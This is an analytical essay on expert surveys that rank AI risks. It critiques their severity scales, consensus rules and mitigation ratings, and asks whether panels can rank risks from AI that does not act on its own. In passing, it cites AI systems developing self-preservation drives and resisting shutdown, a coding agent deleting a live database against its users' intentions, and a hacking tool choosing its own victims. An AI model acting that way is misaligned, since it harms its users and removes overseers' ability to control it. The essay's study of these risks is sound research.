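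One reason is that the list mixes causes with effects. Slattery describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a company rushes out a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under four risks on the list: competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure. Several panellists complained about this. One gave lack of transparency a low rating, saying it was harmful only through other risks on the list. Panellists who agreed on the facts but counted the indirect harm would have rated it higher.

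### How much mitigation would help

With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. These drops are many times larger than the gaps among the top five risks. The probability of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the highest probabilities fell most. Panellists may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know of measures already under way, or high numbers may have more room to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly accounts for the third explanation. In the figures above, mitigation cut the estimated probability by more than half for competitive dynamics but by less than a third for environmental harm, though both started at about the same level. Panellists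 seem to have expected ordinary policy to do much more to reduce the risk from a race between developers than the risk from data centres' energy use.

The ratings don't record which policies the panellists had in mind. The team described mitigations in only one sentence because it feared that details such as a share of national income would anchor the answers. It accepts that panellists may have imagined different measures. One panellist thought the phrase "cost-effective" ruled out the kind of spending that nuclear safety requires. Another noticed that answers tended to fall by 5 or 10 points and wondered how much of this was a habit of choosing round numbers. The fall was statistically clear for all 24 risks, but people asked the same question twice, the second time with safeguards, would probably give a lower answer.

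### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on ordinary five-point scales, which did not let them express uncertainty. They rated seven kinds of organisation or person on both, and also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They considered users of AI and members of the public the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

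The study gives two versions of its consensus rule for these ratings. The methods section requires more than 60 per cent of answers to lie exactly on the median, but the design notes require more than 50 per cent. If 28 of 50 raters (56 per cent) gave the median answer, the item would fail the first version but could pass the second.

Panellists reached consensus on 81 per cent of the vulnerability items with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. The consensus rule doesn't explain this, because only two answers are within one point of a median of 5, while three are within one point of a median of 3. The scale's upper limit may explain part of it, because panellists couldn't rate any group above 5, even if they thought it far more vulnerable than another group they had rated 5.

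Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual and could shrink with better evidence, whereas those about responsibility are mostly about values. For example, one panellist rated governments as minimally responsible for AI fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them, and more data on fraud wouldn't settle that disagreement. The team set no consensus rule for severity because such rules suit single answers rather than probability distributions, so the severity ranking isn't a formal consensus.

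### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

The definitions of the five levels are only roughly equivalent across the ten kinds of harm. If casualties count as deaths, "substantial" starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate one death with $1 million. But "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. At the earlier rate, the financial threshold would be $1 trillion. Financial losses therefore reach the catastrophic level much more easily than deaths do. Saeri and colleagues give the example that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

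The financial threshold for "catastrophic" was originally even lower, at $10 billion. Six experts completed the survey while thinking aloud before the main study, and they objected that this was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level. One panellist asked what to do about such losses. The authors reply that an extra level would have made the task harder for little gain in precision, but they could have closed the gap without one by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

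The definitions also don't say whether to count single disasters or total losses. One panellist treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and judged that losses from AI-assisted scams had already passed that threshold. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the $100 billion in lost pay would count as a catastrophe even if society were flourishing.

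The survey also did not specify what to compare AI's harm with. One panellist described a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that many of them would never get, it is unclear how many of the deaths the formula has caused. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post that announced the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased these dangers, but only become associated with them. A second survey question, about harm from all causes, would have helped to answer him.

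These problems affect how seriously to take the 10 per cent figure. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said in the MIT Sloan press release that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison would be fair for a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths, but panellists could also rate a risk "catastrophic" for financial losses of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, and the results don't show which kind of harm they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it.

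The scale failed completely for one item, the welfare and rights of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm applies to an AI system, so the team told panellists to adapt the column on human rights. Some rated possible suffering by AI systems, and others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems can suffer. One panellist thought there was almost certainly no risk, but said that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be far worse than all factory farming. An average of such answers has no clear meaning. The authors warn that the item's low rating doesn't show that experts consider it unimportant. They left it out of their main figures, but still include it when they report that all 24 risks have more than a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe.

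### Different judges for each risk

Saeri and colleagues let panellists rate only risks in their own subjects because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They concede that specialists may be unusually worried about the risks they study. This could affect the ranking unless all specialists exaggerated equally, which there is no reason to expect. For example, the 34 people who rated environmental harm may have been more or less anxious than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities. As with the Hamburg panel, part of any difference between the ratings of two risks could come from differences between the people who rated them. Analysts could check this by comparing each pair of risks using only the people who rated both.

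The authors also concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, and the prospect of co-authorship may have attracted people who wanted the subject to get more attention. The survey was anonymous and the core team did the analysis, so no panellist could steer the published results, but these safeguards did not affect who joined. The team suggests giving more weight to under-represented groups in future and repeating the survey as AI changes.

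### Why overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

The whole panel chose its top concerns from the full list, so this question avoids the problem of different experts judging different risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6 per cent).

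Overreliance came 8th in this ranking but 20th for severity, perhaps partly because only the 111 experts who called themselves specialists in it rated its severity. Comparing those specialists' top three concerns with the other experts' would show how much of the difference comes from who did the rating.

The severity scale probably explains more. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI systems, weaker social ties and loss of autonomy, but none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers these directly. If a country's people gradually stopped thinking for themselves, the harm might score low in every category. The scale captures some of the damage, such as suicides linked to chatbots or fines for lawyers who cite invented cases, but these are unlikely to reach a million deaths or $100 billion by 2030.

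When choosing their top concerns, panellists also used criteria that the severity question excluded. One said they left out risks that governments and companies would probably control soon, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is hard to reverse. Another chose the related risk of losing human agency because they expected it to be neglected, and because the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes might come within five years, even if those outcomes came later. These are good reasons for someone deciding where to spend money to rank a risk higher than its expected harm by 2030 would suggest.

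The gap between 8th and 20th may also be smaller than it looks. Most severity scores lie close to "substantial", so a small change in score can move a risk several places. The concern ranking has a weakness too, because it depends on how the list divides up a subject. Disinformation and loss of shared reality are separate entries, and between 22 and 44 per cent of panellists chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. If the list had combined them, they could have ranked first.

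## Whether ratings can rank risks from AI that does not act on its own

A panel may be able to rank risks from non-autonomous AI even if nobody can rank the dangers of AI that pursues its own aims. The main reason to think so is that the motives behind non-autonomous AI risks are familiar and much older than computers. For example, a criminal who clones a voice wants money, and a government that buys surveillance software wants control.

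Panellists who understand a motive can work out who would attempt a crime, what skills it takes and what usually stops it. They often have records to work from, since police forces and regulators count frauds and break-ins. Saeri and colleagues name cybercrime as a subject where past cases partly anchor experts' estimates. Conveners can also define the outcome exactly. For example, they could ask for the chance that Americans report more than $5 billion of losses to AI-related fraud in a single year by the end of 2030, using the FBI's annual count, which was $893 million for 2025. They can use the same records to write the calibration questions that Cooke's method needs.

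This argument works for fraud but not for everything people do with AI. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without past frequencies. Their examples are AI welfare, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Power centralisation is a non-autonomous risk with very familiar motives, but there is no long record of technologies that put an economy under the control of a few firms. A record of similar events seems to help raters more than knowing that people are responsible.

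Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divide AI risks into misuse, accidents, agential risks and structural risks. Agential risks come from systems that pursue goals independently. Structural risks come from the way AI changes the setting in which people act. For example, governments may lose confidence in their nuclear deterrents because the command systems contain AI. Most risks in the three classes other than agential risks come from AI that does not act on its own, but the evidence for them varies. Researchers can count victims of misuse and reports of accidents, but a structural change may involve no single event to count.

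### Overlaps, institutions and countermeasures

Risk categories can overlap even when the motives involved are familiar. One panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues imagined the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of personal data and selling it to a government for surveillance. This scenario could count as power centralisation, loss of privacy, or disinformation, whose definition includes malicious surveillance. The ranking of these three risks therefore depends partly on which category panellists put it in.

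The harm also depends on institutions that AI specialists may know little about. Another panellist gave fraud a 5 per cent chance of causing severe harm because criminals might use AI to manipulate someone with privileged access to a hospital, power grid or water system. Whether anyone died would depend on the staff's checks and the back-up equipment. A third panellist expected a much longer chain of events, in which AI companies with more money than they could reinvest would buy land and buildings, raising prices and shutting poorer people out of housing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top severity levels than a gradual social or economic change. If so, experts will rank cyberattacks above inequality even where the eventual harm is equal.

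People can also act on a warning, which may change the ranking. Without new measures, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was about four percentage points lower for environmental harm than for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective measures, both stood at 12 per cent. A ranking therefore needs an assumption about policy, and experts may not expect the policies they want. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), experts rated 52 possible safeguards from 1 to 5. The average was 3.99 for desirability but only 3.21 for the probability of being put in place. An expert who wants a safeguard but doubts that it will come could rate the same risk low or high, depending on whether the question seems to assume the safeguard is in place.

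### Sorting the 24 risks

The list used by Saeri and colleagues does not separate risks by who or what acts, but its definitions allow a rough sorting.

| Who or what acts | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| People (non-autonomous) | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance; loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities; false information; loss of shared reality; disinformation; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams; overreliance; power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm; unreliable systems |
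| The AI system (autonomous) | Misalignment |
| Either (mixed) | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; governance failure; loss of human agency; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
| Neither | AI welfare, where the possible victim is the AI system |

Some of these placements are debatable. A system that invents facts or leaks private data does something nobody intended, but it has no aims, and the harm comes from people's decision to deploy it or rely on it. Loss of human agency covers both people handing over decisions and systems making decisions that reduce human control. Multi-agent risks include collusion between AI systems and cascades of failures in which each system works as designed.

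Competitive dynamics and governance failure both start with people, so sorting risks by original cause would move them to the first row. But panellists did not limit these two risks to human failures. One panellist's comment on competitive dynamics mentioned a rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure, and another's comment on governance failure mentioned loss of control and human extinction.

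Sorted this way, the list has sixteen non-autonomous entries and only one that is clearly autonomous. Non-autonomous risks would therefore fill most of the top ten even if experts considered the two kinds equally dangerous, so the number of places each kind occupies is not evidence of which is more dangerous.

### Misalignment beside three other risks

A comparison of single entries is more informative. The last column below is the share of the original probability that mitigation removed.

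| Risk | Raters | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The panel rated weapons and cyberattacks about four points higher than misalignment, but the interval that Saeri and colleagues give for weapons and cyberattacks alone extends roughly six points either way. The panel therefore did not clearly rate deliberate attacks as more likely to cause catastrophe than AI with conflicting goals.

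The two figures also come from different groups of raters, although many people probably belonged to both. When the whole panel chose its top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first and misalignment did not reach the top five. That is better evidence that these experts worry more about what people will do with AI than about misalignment.

Competitive dynamics is the hardest of the four to interpret. One panellist raised its rating after concluding that races lead companies to cut corners on safety and perhaps to proceed unwisely with self-improving AI, but a resulting disaster could also count as misalignment.

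### Why "dangerous capabilities" cannot be sorted

Dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability of catastrophe of the five most severe risks, so it would be especially useful to know which kind of risk it is. But Saeri and colleagues define it to include misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the entry does not specify a cause.

Panellists had different risks in mind. One counted between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is deliberate use by armed forces. Another was thinking of specialised biology models that could contribute to weapons. A third wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers build larger systems, and are hard to predict or control. All three could have given a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and averaging their answers would have hidden the fact that they were rating different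 risks.

A model could be able to help design a virus for years before anybody used it that way, if anyone ever did, so people rating dangerous capabilities have to imagine the harmful event themselves. The panel's ratings suggest that many imagined only part of what the definition covers. Suppose that any catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent) or from misalignment (17 per cent) would involve dangerous capabilities. The chance of a catastrophe involving them would then range from 21 per cent, if misalignment never caused one without an attack also causing one, to 38 per cent, if the two never occurred together. If the two were independent, it would be 1 − 0.79 × 0.83, or 34 per cent. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent, close to the minimum. Different people rated the three entries, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent.

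The ambiguity also limits how a government can use the result. Panellists who expected mitigation to help may have been thinking of checks on customers, which hinder misuse, or of technical work on AI systems' goals, which does not hinder it.

### Tools or agents

How panellists fill such gaps may depend on what they think an AI system is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts on this subject, about one in ten of the 1,090 people invited. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work.

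The survey's nine agree-disagree statements came from interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections and counterarguments, and reworded the nine most common objections as statements. Some statements favour AI safety work and others oppose it. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

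| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
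| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only 37 per cent expected AI to remain a tool, but the other 63 per cent include people who chose the neutral answer. The overall average was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. In the most popular statement, "catastrophic risks" could mean terrorists with an engineered virus or an AI system that resists control. None of the nine statements mentions fraud, weapons or concentrated power, because the interviews were about existential risk.

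The differences between groups are based on very few respondents. The published occupational shares fit 86 respondents, not 111. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of these researchers rated the statements.

Field describes two clusters of belief. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that operators can always switch a system off. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect AI to have drives for self-preservation tend to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The evidence for these clusters is a network of correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the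 variation in the other (0.25 squared). The method did not sort people into two camps, and many respondents probably hold a mixture of these beliefs.

Respondents familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the agent view. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but just as plausibly, worried people read more about safety. Respondents also read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, which gives Field's explanation little support. However, a short extract is a weak test of what prolonged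 study might do, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

### Does the picture of AI drive the ranking?

Field's survey did not ask anyone to rank risks, so it does not directly test whether ratings can rank risks from AI that does not act on its own. In a hypothetical panel where half the members see AI as a tool and half see it as an agent, the two halves could nearly agree about deliberate attacks but disagree about misalignment.

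| Average chance of catastrophe | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Members with the tool view | 20% | 2% |
| Members with the agent view | 22% | 32% |
| Whole panel, half with each view | 21% | 17% |
| Whole panel, a quarter with the tool view | 21.5% | 24.5% |

The first panel has averages close to the real ones and ranks attacks first. If conveners recruit more people with the agent view, misalignment ranks above attacks, even though nobody has changed an answer. The figure for attacks hardly changes. A ranking of only non-autonomous risks should therefore depend less on this difference in outlook than one that also includes autonomous ones.

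Comments from the real panel suggest that such differences affected the ratings. Commenting on misalignment, one member wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another argued that a coding agent that deletes a company's live database is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one. The two disagreed about what counts as a goal, a question that comes before any estimate of probability.

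Some evidence also comes from O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger survey of AI researchers, in which 51 per cent considered AGI inevitable and 24 per cent did not. Asked what worried them most, 5 per cent of the believers and 1 per cent of the disbelievers named existential risk or the alignment of AI with human aims. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of believers and 10 per cent of disbelievers. Privacy, a risk that does not depend on AI acting on its own, was the main worry for 5 per cent of believers and 2 per cent of disbelievers. Expectations about AI seem to affect worries about both kinds of risk, so leaving misalignment off the list would reduce the problem but not remove it.

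### What earlier surveys counted

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 11 per cent of the respondents who named a country worked in the UK and a quarter were in the United States, though the survey is sometimes taken for a British one because the team works in London. The respondents answered in June and July 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI agents.

Their answers support the view that researchers worry more about how people use AI than about AI acting on its own. Malicious use was the largest category, named by 10.6 per cent, while 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The size of the gap depends partly on the coding, because answers about alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and advanced AI (2.0 per cent) were coded separately. Together with existential risk, they come to at most 9.4 per cent, close to the figure for malicious use. But concerns about people's use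 of AI were also split across several categories, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These concerns are therefore well ahead whether the categories are compared singly or combined.

The term "misuse" was vague. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse said who would do it or how. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but the published example warns of a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. A government couldn't tell from such an answer whether to train users or catch criminals.

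In the 2023 survey that O'Donovan and colleagues criticise for its question about extinction, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. More than half of the respondents said that six of them deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. All three are risks from AI that does not act on its own. A rating of deserved concern is a rating of importance, not an estimate of probability or harm. Field reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents to the same survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10 per cent. Journalists could therefore have cited the survey as evidence that experts fear misinformation or that they fear catastrophe.

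In a Delphi study by Stahl and colleagues, which ran from October 2019 to October 2020, the top-ranked issue depended on the criterion. In the first round, 41 experts named ethical and human rights issues. In the second, 26 experts rated the issues from 1 to 5. Misuse of data ranked first for the number of people affected, bias and discrimination for significance, and lost jobs for likely public attention. Many of the gaps between issues were under 0.15 points, too small to support an exact order. In the third round, 43 people chose the three safeguards they considered most important, and the most popular choice, better testing methods, got 16 votes.

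Stahl and colleagues hoped for a consensus but did not reach one. They attribute this to the breadth of the term "AI" and the links between the issues, since a failure to protect personal data, for example, can also lead to discrimination. Changes in the panel probably also made agreement harder. Only 26 people gave usable answers in the second round, but 43 did in the third and last, so at least 17 of those 43 had given no usable ratings in the second. The responses were anonymous even to the researchers, so they could not track individuals between rounds.

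Kilian and colleagues tried to account for links between issues by building scenarios. They asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities, grouped under 14 headings. Taking one condition from each heading gives 15,116,544 possible combinations, too many to rate, so the team averaged the experts' ratings for pairs of conditions. But an average doesn't give the likelihood of two conditions occurring together. If one has an 80 per cent chance and the other 20, the average is 50, but the chance of both cannot exceed 20. The experts expressed more concern about alignment failures and influence-seeking AI, and more uncertainty about a single powerful agent. These results are better evidence of the experts' views on separate conditions than of the likelihood of any whole scenario.

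### When the system chooses the next step

Sorting risks by who acts gets harder as AI systems do more of the work. People decided to carry out the 2026 intrusions with the AI tool ARTEX, so those intrusions count as a non-autonomous risk. But suppose hackers told such a tool to get into a bank, and it broke into one of the bank's suppliers on its own initiative. That case would be harder to classify, because the hackers would welcome the result but would not have chosen the victim.

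It helps to ask separately who wanted the harm and who chose the harmful step.

| | A person chose the step | The AI system chose the step |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wanted the harm | A criminal has AI write a message to deceive a chosen victim | A hacking tool picks its own victims |
| Nobody wanted the harm | An officer trusts a mistaken warning | A coding agent deletes a live database |

Only the database case is clearly an autonomous risk, because the system acted against its users' intentions. The tool that picks its own victims still serves criminals, but arresting the criminals might come too late to help a supplier they had never heard of. Limiting what a system may do without approval would help in both cases in the right-hand column. The London panel on AI crime could largely ignore such cases in 2019, but a panel meeting now would have to decide where they belong before rating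 them.

### Conditions for a defensible ranking

Conveners should first take causes out of the list of outcomes to avoid counting the same deaths twice. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency matter because they make other events more likely, so a panel can rate them by how much they change the odds of those events. Suppose panellists put the chance of a deadly attack with an AI-designed virus at 5 per cent if companies race and 3 per cent if they agree to hold back. They are then estimating that racing adds two percentage points to the risk.

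The outcomes themselves need a date, a threshold and a named actor, as in this pair:

- By the end of 2030, people use AI to carry out a cyberattack that leaves at least a million people without electricity for three days.
- By the end of 2030, an AI system carries out an attack of the same size against its operators' instructions.

The harm is identical, so any difference between the answers comes from who or what acts. The panel's organisers would also need a rule for attacks whose origin investigators can't establish. Without one, it could be impossible to score the forecasts after such an attack, when they matter most.

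The same people should rate every item on the list. Since few experts know every subject well, conveners could publish the specialists' answers alongside the full panel's. They could also ask each panellist whether future AI systems will have goals of their own. If those who say yes and those who say no rank the risks from non-autonomous AI in the same order, readers can be more confident that the ranking doesn't depend on panellists' general views of AI.

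The ranking should hold under reasonable changes in the calculation. Analysts can recalculate it using medians instead of means, under a different policy assumption, leaving out each profession in turn, and with many panels drawn at random from the real one. Suppose fraud ranks above disinformation in 97 per cent of the random panels under business as usual, but in only 60 per cent when experts are asked to assume new safeguards. The conveners could then publish fraud above disinformation under business as usual, and a tie under new safeguards.

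None of these surveys meets all four conditions. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the same people answered the concern question for every risk, but it did not define outcomes. The severity question defined levels of harm, but each risk had different raters. Fraud and cyberattacks are the best candidates for a first attempt, because police forces and companies already record victims and losses. Power centralisation would need an agreed measure first. One panellist suggested the ten biggest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The panellist put this share at 38 per cent but conceded that it may just reflect a stock-market bubble.
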